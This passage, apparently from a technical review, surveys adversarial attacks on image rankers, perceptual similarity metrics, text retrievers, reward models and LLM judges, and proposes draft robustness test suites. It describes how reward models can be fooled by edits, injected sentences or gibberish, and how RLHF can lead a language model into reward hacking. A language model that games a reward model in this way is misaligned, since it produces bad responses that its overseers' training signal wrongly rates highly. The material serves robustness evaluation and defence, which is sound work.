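| Candidate, raise | Move a random candidate up for one query | Percentile | 2z |
| Candidate, lower | Move a candidate from the top 1% down | Percentile | 100 − z |
| Query, raise | Alter the query so that a random candidate moves up | Percentile | 2z |
| Query, lower | Alter the query so that a top candidate moves down | Percentile | 100 − z |
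| Targeted mismatch | Make the query resemble a random other image | Cosine similarity | 100(1 − z) |
| Embedding shift | Move the query's embedding as far as possible | Distance; Recall@1 | 100(1 − z/2); z |
| Learning to misrank | Bring wrong matches closer and push right ones away | Recall@1 | z |
| Greedy misranking | Move the query towards the nearest wrong match | Recall@1 | z |
| Greedy translocation | Push the top result out of the first four | Share that stay | z |

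The score is the average of ten converted results. Two of them come from embedding shift, so that attack counts twice. For the undefended MNIST model, the average is 13.3, which matches the published score.

The paper compares undefended models with two forms of adversarial training. Embedding-shift training uses images altered to move their embeddings as far as possible. In anti-collapse training, an attack pulls together the embeddings of an image that matches the query and one that does not, and the model learns to separate them. Each cell below gives the robustness score, followed by Recall@1 on clean images in brackets.

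| Collection | Undefended | Embedding-shift training | Anti-collapse training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 13.3 (99.0) | 40.5 (98.3) | 78.6 (98.6) |
| Fashion-MNIST | 4.5 (87.6) | 36.4 (78.6) | 67.7 (79.4) |
| Birds | 3.8 (53.9) | 5.3 (8.5) | 33.9 (27.5) |
| Cars | 3.6 (62.5) | 7.3 (30.7) | 38.6 (43.4) |
| Online products | 4.0 (62.9) | 31.7 (46.0) | 50.8 (47.5) |

Anti-collapse training has the highest score on all five collections, but on photographs of birds it halves the clean Recall@1.

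The separate results show why the score needs several attacks. Of the three attacks with reported Recall@1, embedding shift was the strongest on the undefended MNIST model, leaving Recall@1 at 0.6%, compared with 10.5% for greedy misranking and 21.7% for learning to misrank. On the model trained with embedding shift, it was the weakest, leaving 78.4%, compared with 58.6% for learning to misrank and 31.6% for greedy misranking. Testing that model with embedding shift alone would have given a Recall@1 more than twice as high as testing it with greedy misranking.

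Averaging hides some of this. The best score in the table, 78.6, includes a result of 1.1 for greedy translocation, which means the top result almost always dropped out of the first four under that attack.

A model can also gain points by becoming useless for ranking. One bird model, which combined embedding-shift training with a different way of choosing training examples, had a clean Recall@1 of only 6.3%. Attacks could move its embeddings by just 0.013, perhaps because the embeddings all lay close together. This small shift accounted for 9.9 of its 20.6 points. The equivalent anti-collapse model had a higher clean Recall@1, 18.5%, but scored only 12.6. The paper warns that shrinking the embedding space reduces the shift without making a model more robust.

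Poor clean accuracy can lower the score too. Three of the ten numbers are Recall@1 under attack, which can hardly exceed Recall@1 on clean images. For the bird model with anti-collapse training, this limits the score to about 78 even if no attack does any harm. Readers therefore need the clean Recall@1 alongside the score, and preferably the ten separate results.

### The missing gradient-free attack

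The score deliberately excludes gradient-free and transfer attacks. *Adversarial Attack and Defense in Deep Ranking* argues that these are much harder to carry out than white-box attacks, so a model that resists white-box attacks will probably resist them too. Greedy translocation, one of the attacks in the suite, is a simplified version of a published black-box attack. It keeps only that attack's goal and uses PGD to search, like the rest of the suite.

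The argument holds for models with informative gradients but fails under gradient masking, where the white-box attack is harder to carry out than the black-box one. For example, Square Attack, which is black-box, lowered the accuracy of the classifier by Xiao and colleagues more than any gradient-based attack in AutoAttack did.

Suppose someone puts a rounding function such as Goodfellow's staircase in front of the undefended MNIST model, so that the gradient with respect to the image is zero. None of the nine attacks would then move its image from the starting point. The results for raising a candidate would stay near 100, those for lowering one would stay near 98 and 99.5, and Recall@1 would stay at 99.0 under all three attacks for which it is reported. The embeddings would not shift, and the top result would keep its place. Even with a zero for targeted mismatch, the score would be about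 89, compared with 78.6 for the best defended model. An undefended model with masked gradients would therefore come first. This calculation uses the paper's published clean results, but nobody appears to have run the experiment.

The paper does not test its assumption, and it leaves for future work whether black-box attacks still work against strongly defended ranking models. Square Attack would be simple to add. It should compare distances rather than ranks, because a rank, like a rounded rating, stays the same after most changes.

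*Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models* (2026) describes two defences that came after anti-collapse training. One adjusts the difficulty of the attacked training examples, and the other perturbs queries and candidates separately. The paper reports that this line of work still lowers clean Recall@1 by about 15 to 26 points on the bird and product collections. It is unclear whether any of these defences came with a revised score.

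### Choosing between two images

Some ranking tests reduce to classification. In a two-alternative forced choice, people see a reference image and two variants and choose the variant that looks closer to the reference. A similarity metric, a model that measures how alike two images look, makes the same choice by comparing each variant's distance from the reference. The metric's score is the share of its choices that match people's. Because there are only two possible answers, the two distances can serve as a classifier's logits.

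In *LipSim*, Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues (2023) used this to attack DreamSim, a leading similarity metric that joins the embeddings of three networks. They treated the two distances as logits and ran APGD with the cross-entropy loss, altering only the reference image. They also trained their own metric, LipSim, to imitate DreamSim while limiting how quickly its embeddings can change as the image changes. The table shows the percentage agreement with people under different l2 budgets.

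| Metric | No attack | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamSim | 96.16 | 46.27 | 16.66 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| LipSim | 85.58 | 82.89 | 79.82 | 72.20 | 61.84 |

Guessing would agree with people about half the time, so a score of 0.93 means that the attack reverses nearly every correct choice.

In the same paper, models scored much higher under weaker attacks. An iterative attack with momentum left DreamSim at 52.69% with an l2 budget of 2.0, compared with 0.93% under APGD. Ordinary PGD with an l∞ budget of 0.03 left LipSim at 75.27%, compared with 15.19% under APGD. Ghazanfari and colleagues interpret LipSim's steady scores under PGD as evidence of stability, but the APGD result suggests that PGD was not finding the harmful changes. LipSim's score under the momentum attack also rose from 79.99% to 80.10% when the l2 budget increased from 1.0 to 2.0, which is another sign of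 an incomplete search.

Cross-entropy is safer here than on a classifier with large logits. DreamSim's distance is 1 minus the cosine similarity of the embeddings, so two distances can differ by at most 2. The probability of the correct choice therefore cannot exceed 1/(1 + e⁻²), or about 0.88, so overconfidence does not make the gradient vanish unless someone first multiplies the distances by a large factor.

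With only two logits, however, a second loss adds nothing. The cross-entropy gradient given earlier reduces to

$$
\nabla_x \mathrm{CE}=-(1-p_y)\,\big(\nabla_x z_y-\nabla_x z_{o}\big),
$$

where y is the correct variant and o the other one. Any loss that grows as the correct variant loses its lead has a gradient in this same direction. The DLR loss is not available at all, because its denominator needs a third logit. These two points are derivations from the definitions. For variety, a suite for two-way choices has to rely on random starts, on FAB and on Square Attack.

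### What LipSim's certificate adds

LipSim comes with a certificate as well as measured scores. Its network is built so that an embedding can never move further than the image does, measured by l2 length. (Mathematicians call such a function 1-Lipschitz.) All embeddings f(x) have length 1. Let M be the correct variant's lead, the difference between the two distances, and let x₀ and x₁ be the variants. If an attacker changes the reference x by δ, the new lead is

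$$
M' = M+\big\langle f(x+\delta)-f(x),\; f(x_1)-f(x_0)\big\rangle \;\ge\; M-\lVert\delta\rVert_2\,\lVert f(x_0)-f(x_1)\rVert_2
$$

when x₁ is the correct variant. The choice is therefore safe against any change shorter than M divided by the distance between the variants' embeddings. If the metric's distances are 0.30 and 0.50, M is 0.20. If the variants' embeddings are 0.8 apart, no change to the reference shorter than 0.25 can flip the choice.

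The formula covers changes to the reference. If the attacker alters one of the variants instead, only one distance changes, and by the paper's general bound it changes by no more than the length of the alteration. The choice in the example would then be safe up to 0.20. This second limit follows from the paper's result but does not appear in the paper.

The LipSim version with a clean score of 85.58% has a certified score of 62.88% at a budget of 36/255 and 11.18% at 108/255 (about 0.42). Under APGD, it scored 82.89% at the larger budget of 0.5. Its true score under attack at 0.42 must lie between 11.18% and 85.58%, and these results don't narrow that range much further. Training for a larger margin raised the certified score at 108/255 to 23.46% but lowered the clean score to 82.89%. For searches among many candidates, *RetrievalGuard* (2022) offers provable robustness for the nearest result.

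### A second test of the same metrics

Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) retested DreamSim and LipSim in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* and compared them with metrics of their own. They built these metrics by retraining the image encoder of CLIP, a network trained on images and their captions, on attacked photographs. They also altered the reference image, reasoning that this affects both comparisons, and used 100 iterations of APGD with cross-entropy. The figures are again percentage agreement with people on NIGHTS, the dataset Ghazanfari and colleagues used.

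| Metric | No attack | l∞, 4/255 | l2, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamSim | 96.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| LipSim, trained for a larger lead | 85.1 | 32.8 | 53.1 |
| Ordinary CLIP | 87.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Robust CLIP | 92.3 | 81.9 | 78.5 |
| Robust CLIP, then trained on NIGHTS | 95.0 | 87.2 | 84.5 |

Under an l2 budget of 3, the best version of LipSim scored 53.1% here, compared with 61.84% in its own paper. The clean scores also differ, so the two studies may have tested different versions of the metric, and the gap doesn't prove that the first attack was weak.

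Robust training raised CLIP's clean score by five points here, although it usually lowers accuracy on clean inputs. The robustness depends on the images. On BAPPS, a collection of small image patches, the robust CLIP metric's score fell from 74.1% on clean inputs to 26.8% under the l∞ attack and 15.8% under the l2 attack.

Croce and colleagues ran several of the checks for gradient masking described earlier. Scores fell to zero with a large enough budget, more iterations made no significant difference, and Square Attack did not improve on the white-box results. Their checks are more thorough than those in the other studies in this area, although the reported scores come from a single attack with a single loss.

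### Attacking one of the variants

*Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (Ghildyal and Liu, 2023) alters a variant instead of the reference, so its attack corresponds to a candidate attack. For each of 12,227 BAPPS choices on which all the human judges agreed, it attacks the variant that the metric rated closer to the reference and tries to make the metric prefer the other. The table gives the share of choices that flipped, among those where the metric had agreed with the judges.

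| Metric | FGSM | PGD | One-pixel attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain l2 distance | 39% | 24% | 43% |
| SSIM | 70% | 54% | 18% |
| WaDIQaM-FR | 87% | 100% | 31% |
| LPIPS (AlexNet) | 64% | 78% | 82% |
| DISTS | 27% | 21% | 67% |

The One-pixel attack searches for a single pixel to change without using gradients. It keeps a population of candidate changes and combines the better ones. DISTS looks like the most robust metric under PGD, but the One-pixel attack flipped more than three times as many of its choices as PGD did. WaDIQaM-FR is the weakest metric under PGD but the second most robust under the One-pixel attack. A suite without a gradient-free attack would therefore rank these metrics very differently.

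The comparison does not prove that DISTS masks its gradients, because the attacks had different budgets. PGD could change every value by up to 0.03 on a scale from −1 to 1, whereas the One-pixel attack limits how many pixels change but not by how much. PGD also took at most about 30 steps of 0.001, only just enough to reach its limit if every step went in the same direction. FGSM had a larger budget of 0.05, which may be why it did more damage than PGD to DISTS, SSIM and the plain distance.

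Ghildyal and Liu used a loss based on the ratio of the two distances, but found that the attacked variant's distance alone gave similar results for the One-pixel attack. This is expected from the earlier derivation, because the attack changes only that distance and both losses increase with it.

They also tested whether attacks transfer between metrics. An attack that shifts pixels slightly, instead of changing their brightness, produced 2,726 altered images that fooled LPIPS and still looked unchanged. The same images flipped between 2% and 31% of the choices that other metrics had made correctly. Adding ten steps of PGD usually raised this share, for example from 6% to 28% for another version of LPIPS. Shifting pixels can change their values by more than an l∞ budget allows, so a suite would have to report such an attack under a separate threat model.

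### From two candidates to a whole collection

With three or more candidates, a query attack can use more of AutoAttack. In the earlier example, the candidates are at distances 0.40 (A), 0.60 (B) and 0.90, and the negative distances serve as logits. If A is the correct result, the DLR loss is (−0.60 + 0.40)/(−0.40 + 0.90) = −0.4, and it reaches zero when B is as close as A. Targeted DLR needs a fourth candidate. In a candidate attack, only one distance changes, so adding candidates gives DLR no new direction.

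A tester who measures Recall@1 can go further and turn the whole search into a classifier. For each label k, let the logit be

$$
z_k=-\min_{x\,:\,\mathrm{label}(x)=k} d(q,x),
$$

the negative distance from the query to the nearest candidate with that label. The predicted class is then the label of the top result, and the classifier's accuracy equals Recall@1. All four members of AutoAttack can attack this classifier through the query, provided that the collection has at least four labels. The candidates' embeddings stay the same, so the tester can compute them once. One weakness is that the nine target classes cover only a small part of a collection with hundreds of labels. The standard greedy misranking attack, by comparison, aims at a single wrong candidate.

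The following draft combines these derivations. Like the draft for regression models, it is unpublished and untested.

| Image altered | Members | Quantity attacked | Result to record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query | The four AutoAttack members | Label logits from the nearest candidates | Whether the top result has the right label |
| Candidate | APGD from the original and from a random start; Square Attack | Distance from the query, once down and once up | Highest and lowest percentile reached |
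| Reference in a two-way choice | APGD with cross-entropy and random starts; FAB; Square Attack | Difference between the two distances | Whether the choice flips |

A tester without labels could add an attack on the embedding shift to the first row. This attack needs a random start for the same reason that an attack on the squared deviation from a clean prediction does.

The tester should also decide what the attacker knows about the collection. Croce and colleagues tested a filter that labels an image as safe or unsafe according to its nearest neighbour among 1,500 stored images. Their attacker knew the network but not the stored images, so it moved each unsafe image towards 16 other safe images. With a budget of 8/255, the filter recognised 4.2% of the unsafe images when it was based on ordinary CLIP and 75.0% when it was based on a robust CLIP. They ran the same attack on another filter,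 which had been used to screen a large public image collection. Its accuracy on unsafe images was 28.2% when the attacker knew only its embedding network, and 0% when the attacker knew the whole system. The robust CLIP filter's 75.0% may therefore also fall if the attacker knows the stored images.

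## Building a suite for text rankers and reward models

Search engines and chatbot developers use models that score text. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) tests three kinds with the same attacks. A retriever turns the query and every passage in a collection into embeddings and scores each passage by its similarity to the query, as in image search. A reranker then rescores the top passages, reading each one together with the query. A reward model scores a language model's response to a prompt. Developers train it on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one chosen as better and one rejected.

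People attack retrievers and rerankers to get advertising or misinformation into search results. A reward model can be exploited even if nobody means harm. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. If the reward model overrates some kind of bad response, training tends to make that kind more common, which is known as reward hacking. Training uses the reward model's scores but not its gradients, so RLHF works like a gradient-free attack with a very large number of queries.

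### What changes when the input is text

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. An attack can raise a pixel value by 1/255, but it can't change a token by a similarly small amount because tokens are discrete. PGD can shift a token's embedding slightly, but the shifted embedding usually matches no token, so an attacker couldn't enter it as text.

Text also has no natural ε. The number of edits is easy to count, but it is a poor measure of how much the text has changed for a reader. Changing "safe" to "unsafe" adds only two characters and reverses the meaning, while a paraphrase can replace nearly every word and preserve it.

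An edit can also change the score that a text deserves. If an attack adds facts about caffeine to an irrelevant passage, the passage deserves a higher score for a query about caffeine. A tester can allow only edits that preserve meaning, start from a text so poor that edits are unlikely to make it deserve a high score, or let the attacker write freely and have a judge assess the result. Each choice creates a different threat model, so success rates measured under one don't apply to the others.

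### Five attacks on text

Tamber and colleagues mostly start from poor text. In one example, an attack must move a passage about trees to first place for a query about whether caffeine is a narcotic.

| Attack | Change | Uses gradients | Counts as a success if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character and word edits | Insert, delete or swap characters; duplicate, delete or swap words | No | The poor text ranks first or outscores the chosen response |
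| HotFlip | Replace tokens that the gradient picks out | Yes | As above |
| Masked-model swaps | Replace words with others that fit the context | No | As above |
| Sentence injection | Insert an unrelated sentence into a good text | No | The score rises at all |
| Query injection | Insert the query into an irrelevant passage | No | The passage ranks first |

The last attack applies only to retrievers and rerankers. For the first three, success with a reward model means a flipped pair.

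HotFlip estimates the effect of each possible swap from a single gradient. If the current token has embedding e_a, the replacement has embedding e_b and the score is s, then

$$
s_b-s_a\;\approx\;(e_b-e_a)\cdot\nabla_{e_a}s .
$$

This linear estimate is reliable only for small changes, and a token swap is a large one. The attack therefore runs the model on the most promising swaps to measure their actual effects.

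A masked language model is a separate network trained to predict hidden words. The attack hides a word, gets candidate replacements from this network and tests them on the scoring model. The edited text is often more readable than HotFlip's, and the candidates don't depend on the scoring model's gradients.

The three editing attacks share one search method, known as beam search:

1. Make 16 variants of each of the 16 current versions of the text, which gives 256 candidates.
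2. Score every candidate with the model under test.
3. Keep the 16 best for the next step. Up to eight of them may be survivors from the previous step.
4. Stop when the attack succeeds or after 512 steps.

A full search scores about 131,000 candidates, 26 times as many as Square Attack tries in AutoAttack. The passage about trees reached first place in the retriever's ranking after 407 character and word edits, 113 masked-model swaps or 40 HotFlip swaps.

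Starting from poor text does not fully solve the problem that edits can change the text's merit. The masked-model swaps added coffee cravings and stimulation to the passage about trees, which made it slightly more relevant, though it still didn't answer the query. In an attack on a reward model, swaps turned the last steps of a harmful guide into warnings against misuse. The first five steps were unchanged, so the guide still deserved a lower score than a refusal, but part of its rise in score was justified.

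### Results on reward models

For reward models, Tamber and colleagues took prompts with one chosen and three rejected responses from RewardBench 2, a public benchmark. They removed every prompt on which any tested model already preferred a rejected response, then sampled 100 of the rest. This gave the attacks 300 rejected responses, and every success reflects vulnerability rather than ordinary inaccuracy. However, the test set depends on which models are compared, so adding a weak model would remove prompts and could change every other model's result.

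The reward model is a version of Llama with 3 billion parameters. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded after different kinds of adversarial training, with the average number of steps in brackets. Failed attacks count as 512 steps.

| Training | Character and word edits | HotFlip | Masked-model swaps | Sentence injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.3 (98) | 95.3 (94) | 99.3 (49) | 2.33 |
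| Character and word edits | 67.0 (256) | 88.0 (176) | 96.0 (71) | 1.79 |
| HotFlip | 73.7 (226) | 68.3 (258) | 97.0 (76) | 2.04 |
| PGD on embeddings | 89.0 (148) | 92.7 (123) | 98.0 (66) | 1.99 |
| Injection | 85.0 (163) | 92.0 (142) | 97.7 (74) | 0.03 |
| Paraphrases | 92.7 (128) | 94.0 (118) | 98.7 (61) | 2.23 |
| All except paraphrases | 62.7 (276) | 64.7 (272) | 97.0 (83) | 0.03 |

After HotFlip training, almost a third of the responses withstand HotFlip but only 3% withstand masked-model swaps, so a tester who used only HotFlip would overestimate the protection. A gradient-free attack that beats a white-box one is often a sign of gradient masking, but this is weaker evidence for text, because a sound gradient can still mispredict the effect of a large swap. Masked-model swaps also beat HotFlip on the model without HotFlip training. HotFlip training also made character and word edits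 less successful, which masking cannot explain because those edits use no gradients.

The strongest attack depends on the kind of model. Against the untrained retriever, HotFlip needed 16 steps on average, while masked-model swaps needed 34. Against the untrained reward model, masked-model swaps needed about half as many steps as HotFlip.

Training against one attack sometimes made another more successful. Training the reranker on sentence injection cut that attack's success rate from 21.1% to 0.2% but raised HotFlip's from 97.9% to 100%. Training it on character and word edits cut their success rate from 94.2% to 75.6% but raised sentence injection's to 23.0%. Reward models were partly an exception, because injection training protected them against edits better than PGD training did.

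Larger models were not reliably more robust. Among three Skywork-Reward-V2 reward models, character and word edits succeeded on 86.0% of responses for the 1-billion-parameter model, 57.3% for the 3-billion-parameter model and 84.0% for the 8-billion-parameter model. Sentence injection succeeded most often against the largest model.

### Small budgets flatter the model

Tamber and colleagues repeated one test with a smaller search of 8 beams, 8 variants per beam and 128 steps, which has a sixteenth as many candidates as the full search. They used character and word edits to attack two retrievers, one without adversarial training and one with strong training against the same edits.

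| Retriever | Success with the small search | Success with the full search |
|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 72.16% | 99.66% |
| Strong training | 9.28% | 78.01% |

The trained retriever seems to withstand nine in ten attacks with the small search, but withstands about two in ten with the full search. The training helps, but much of its apparent protection comes from making the search take longer.

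For that reason, they also report the average number of steps, which can differ between models even when every attack succeeds. HotFlip defeated every version of the retriever every time, but it needed 24 steps with combined training and 16 without it. Step counts are comparable only within one attack, because a step may change a single character in one attack and a whole word in another.

### Using the reward models for training

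To see whether robustness matters in practice, Tamber and colleagues used their reward models to train chatbots. They compared an ordinary 8-billion-parameter reward model with versions that had gone through the combined adversarial training. They used a penalty to keep each chatbot close to its original version, and tried it at two strengths.

Another language model, Gemini 3 Flash, compared the chatbots' answers to 1,774 prompts, with each pair shown in both orders. With the weaker penalty, it preferred the chatbot trained on the medium-strength robust reward model in 46.3% of comparisons and the one trained on the ordinary reward model in 42.6%. With the stronger penalty, the figures were 46.1% and 39.9%. Both differences are statistically significant. The chatbots trained on robust reward models also drifted less from their starting point.

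Better accuracy might explain some of this, since the medium-strength reward model scored 67.8% on ordinary benchmarks and the ordinary model 66.9%. But the high-strength version scored only 67.1%, with a slightly worse loss on held-out data, and its chatbots did about as well as those from the medium-strength version. This suggests that robustness itself helps. The evidence for less reward hacking is indirect, however, because it consists of one automated judge's preferences and the smaller drift.

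### How close these tests come to a suite

The five attacks have most of the features of a fixed suite. All but HotFlip are gradient-free, the three editing attacks have the same budget, and the settings are the same for every model. A reward model outputs a single number, so, as with image quality, a different loss would add nothing. The attacks differ instead in how they propose edits. The shared beam search is a weakness, because anything that disrupts it, such as rounding a model's scores, could hamper all three editing attacks at once.

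The published results list success rates by attack and don't combine them for each input, but rough bounds can be derived here from those rates. After combined training, masked-model swaps defeated 97.0% of the 300 rejected responses, so at most nine withstood every attack. A prompt is safe only if all three of its rejected responses withstand every attack, which leaves at most three safe prompts in 100. For the untrained model, at most two responses survived, so no prompt was safe. A worst-case success rate at this budget would therefore barely distinguish the two models, although one is clearly harder to attack.

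Sentence injection needs a different treatment. Tamber and colleagues tried at least 100 random sentences on each text and reported the average success rate. The untrained reward model's rate of 2.33% could mean that a few responses are highly vulnerable or that almost every response has two or three sentences that raise its score. A worst-case test would count a response as vulnerable if any of the sentences succeeds. The criterion is also stricter on the model than the others, since even a tiny rise counts as a failure when the better response still scores higher.

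### Attackers that write their own responses

Edits cover only part of what a language model might do to a reward model during training. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, train a language model to be the attacker. Their method, Adv-RM, uses the target reward model R₁ and a second reward model R₂. If a response y to prompt x scores higher on R₁ than the average ordinary response, the attacker receives the reward

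$$
R_1(x,y)-\lambda R_2(x,y),
$$

with λ set to between 8 and 12. Otherwise its reward is lower. The attacker therefore learns to write responses that the target rates well and the second model rates very badly.

Bukharin and colleagues compare the target with a reference judge to decide whether an attack has succeeded. Under the standard criterion, the target must score the attacker's response higher than another response, while the judge scores it lower. Two responses of similar quality can meet this criterion by chance, so a strict version requires the target's score for the attacker's response to be above average for the prompt and the judge's score to be more than 1.96 standard deviations below average. Bukharin and colleagues describe the judge's cutoff as the bottom 5%, although for a normal distribution it would be the bottom 2.5%.

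In a first experiment, a large reward model served as the judge and also labelled the training data for R₁ and R₂. Adv-RM met both criteria on all 128 test prompts. TextFooler, an older attack that replaces words with synonyms, met the standard criterion on 18.8% of the prompts and never met the strict one.

Bukharin and colleagues then attacked three leading reward models, with people and two language models as judges. The table shows success rates in per cent under the standard criterion. "Overlong training" means ordinary RLHF run for three times the best number of steps.

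| Target and attack | People | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 27B: TextFooler | 20 | 56 | 2 |
| Skywork 27B: overlong training | 20 | 32 | 14 |
| Skywork 27B: Adv-RM | 100 | 99 | 99 |
| Nemotron 70B: Adv-RM | 83 | 71 | 24 |
| Nemotron 340B: Adv-RM | 79 | 76 | 82 |

Adv-RM found a different weakness in each target. The Skywork model gave high scores to responses that repeated the prompt, Nemotron 70B to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and Nemotron 340B to responses without punctuation.

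An attack's measured success rate depends heavily on the judge. For the same attack on Nemotron 70B, the rate is 83% according to people and 24% according to Llama 405B. Bukharin and colleagues suggest that adversarial responses may fool language-model judges too, so that these judges underestimate the damage. Language-model judges can also overestimate it. TextFooler's success rate on the Skywork model was 56% according to DeepSeek-R1 and 20% according to people. The judge also affects which attack appears stronger. On the same model, TextFooler ranked above overlong training with DeepSeek-R1 as the judge and below it with Llama 405B. The human figures are uncertain by five or six points in most cases, because the four annotators rated only 50 samples per method.

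*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found a similar problem with language models that judge whether an attack has made a chatbot produce harmful text. The judges' accuracy, measured against 6,642 human-verified labels, often fell to near chance, and part of the reported success of many attacks came from the judges' mistakes. A suite with a reference judge therefore needs a sample of human judgments for each attack and each target, not just one overall check of the judge.

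Using a second reward model means the test can miss errors that both models share, because the attacker is not rewarded for a bad response that R₁ and R₂ both overrate. R₂ also varied between targets, because Nemotron 70B was R₂ for the other two targets but needed a different R₂ when it was the target itself. Attacks found on one target transferred weakly or not at all to another, so a tester cannot reuse the successful responses as a fixed test. Only the training recipe can stay the same, and running it takes about 192 GPU-hours per target. The HotFlip test by Tamber and colleagues takes about 24 GPU-hours on a newer type of GPU.

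Adding about 1,000 of Adv-RM's adversarial responses to the training data made reward models more robust, and RLHF could run two to three times as long before the chatbot's quality fell. After two rounds of this training, Adv-RM's attacks no longer succeeded. This is only weak evidence that the reward models would resist other attacks, since they had been trained against this one.

### Gibberish that outscores good answers

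In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) attack reward models with text that is obviously not an answer, so they don't need a judge. A language model writes a response, and a fixed rule replaces each token with another, which destroys the meaning. The reward model scores the result, and they train the language model to raise that score. The method is gradient-free and needs no second reward model.

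The main target, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, ranked first on RewardBench 2. It gave GPT-5's answers an average score of 17.48. With one replacement rule, the gibberish averaged 43.78, and all 800 responses outscored GPT-5's answer to the same prompt. With another rule, 97.6% did. Random tokens averaged −3.42 and never outscored GPT-5's answers, so the attacker had to find particular patterns rather than rely on the model overrating any unfamiliar text.

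With the second rule, the responses had up to 2,048 tokens. At full length, their average score was over 30, but when they were cut to 1,792 tokens it was only about 7, well below the score of GPT-5's answers. A test with a slightly lower length limit would have made the reward model look safe from this attack, just as a small search made the retriever look safe.

### Fixed collections of altered text

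Some benchmarks give every model the same altered texts without running a search. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) applies 28 changes to an earlier version of RewardBench, including paraphrases, typos, extra quotation marks and comments in code. It then measures how often a reward model still prefers the chosen response. Quotation marks around an answer may look odd and justifiably lower its raw score, but if both responses get the same marks, their order should stay the same.

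Even these simple changes greatly reduced accuracy. In the mathematics prompts, the chosen and rejected responses always gave their final answers in different formats. When Wu and colleagues swapped the formats, one model's accuracy fell from over 95% to 73%. The scoring model with the highest accuracy on the original benchmark lost its lead under 18 of the 28 changes. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) later used the modified benchmark to compare three training methods, so it already serves as a common test.

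Wu and colleagues did not tailor any of their 28 changes to the model under test, and they expect targeted attacks to do more harm. Training a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores reduced its loss of accuracy under these changes from 16.6 to 8.7 percentage points on difficult chat prompts. In tests by Tamber and colleagues, paraphrase training reduced HotFlip's success rate only from 95.3% to 94.0%. The training data and methods differ, but both results are consistent with paraphrase training protecting against ordinary variation while leaving many harmful inputs that a targeted search can find.

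*HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) presents 1,203 pairs of responses in which the worse one contains a single deliberate flaw, such as false authority or a missing caveat. For the legal and policy questions, a language model wrote the flawed versions at the same length as the originals, and law students supervised by attorneys checked every pair. The better response in each pair is known in advance, so the test needs no judge.

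The eight reward models preferred the better response in 67.5% to 84.1% of pairs, but these averages hide severe weaknesses on some types of flaw. One model with an average of 74.2% chose correctly in only 21.4% of the pairs with missing caveats. The ranking also depends on whether models are compared by their average or by their worst result. The model with the best average, 84.1%, scored 60.9% on its worst type of flaw, while the model with the second-best average, 82.8%, scored at least 65.7% on every type.

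### Language models as judges

Many developers use a general language model as a judge by prompting it to grade a text or choose between two. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) describes RobustJudge, an automated framework that tests 15 attacks and 8 defences on such judges. The framework found weaknesses that individual attacks missed.

A robustness result for a judge applies only to the combination of model and instruction template tested. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, reports that changing the template alone shifted robustness by up to 40 percentage points in the RobustJudge experiments. The survey also describes a test of Alibaba's commercial judging service, which withstood the usual attacks, but combining persuasive content with a long irrelevant ending raised its average sub-scores from about 1.5 to over 6.0. Running each attack separately would have missed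 this, so a suite for judges should include at least one combined attack.

*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) finds that attacks that change the judge's instructions are considerably more effective than those that change only the text under review. The two need separate threat models, because someone who submits an essay for grading normally cannot rewrite the grader's instructions. The study treats the share of failed attacks as an estimate of robustness that holds only for a fixed family of attacks and a fixed protocol, and the results of a suite should be read the same way.

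### A draft suite

The draft below builds on the attacks by Tamber and colleagues. Like the drafts for regression and image ranking, it is unpublished and untested. It changes sentence injection to insert the sentence into the worse text, so that all four attacks have the same criterion of success.

| Member | Search | What it needs from the model | Result to record for each text |
|---|---|---|---|
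| Character and word edits | Beam search, 512 steps | Scores | Steps until it overtakes the better text |
| Masked-model swaps | Beam search, 512 steps | Scores | Steps until it overtakes the better text |
| HotFlip | Beam search, 512 steps | Scores and gradients | Steps until it overtakes the better text |
| Sentence injection | A fixed list of sentences, each at the start, middle and end | Scores | Whether any version overtakes the better text |

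For retrievers and rerankers, the tester can add query injection at the same three positions. A trained attacker belongs in a separate test because it writes whole responses instead of editing given ones. The gibberish attack is the easier one to standardise because it needs no second reward model or judge.

To keep the suite fixed, the tester has to publish the prompts, the list of sentences, the random seeds and the exact version of the masked language model. People should also read a sample of the texts from successful attacks, particularly those made by masked-model swaps, and report how many now deserve their higher score.

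## Combining the attacks and reporting the worst case

Running a suite produces a grid of results, one for each attack on each input. Published studies use different methods to reduce such grids to a single figure, and the choice of method can give a robust accuracy of 73% or 20% on the same small grid.

### Three summaries of one grid

Let e(a, i) be the error on input i under attack a, with m attacks and n inputs. Let s(a, i) be 1 if that error is within the tolerance τ and 0 if it is not. The three common summaries of robust accuracy R and mean error E are

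$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{mean over attacks:}\quad & R=\frac{1}{mn}\sum_a\sum_i s(a,i), & E&=\frac{1}{mn}\sum_a\sum_i e(a,i)\\
\text{worst single attack:}\quad & R=\min_a\frac1n\sum_i s(a,i), & E&=\max_a\frac1n\sum_i e(a,i)\\
\text{per-input worst case:}\quad & R=\frac1n\sum_i\min_a s(a,i), & E&=\frac1n\sum_i\max_a e(a,i)
\end{aligned}
$$

The last two lines differ only in the order of operations. To find the worst single attack, the tester averages each attack's results over the inputs and then picks the attack with the worst average. To find the per-input worst case, the tester picks the worst attack for each input and then averages those results.

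The following grid is a made-up example with three attacks, five inputs and a tolerance of 0.5.

| Input | Attack A | Attack B | Attack C | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
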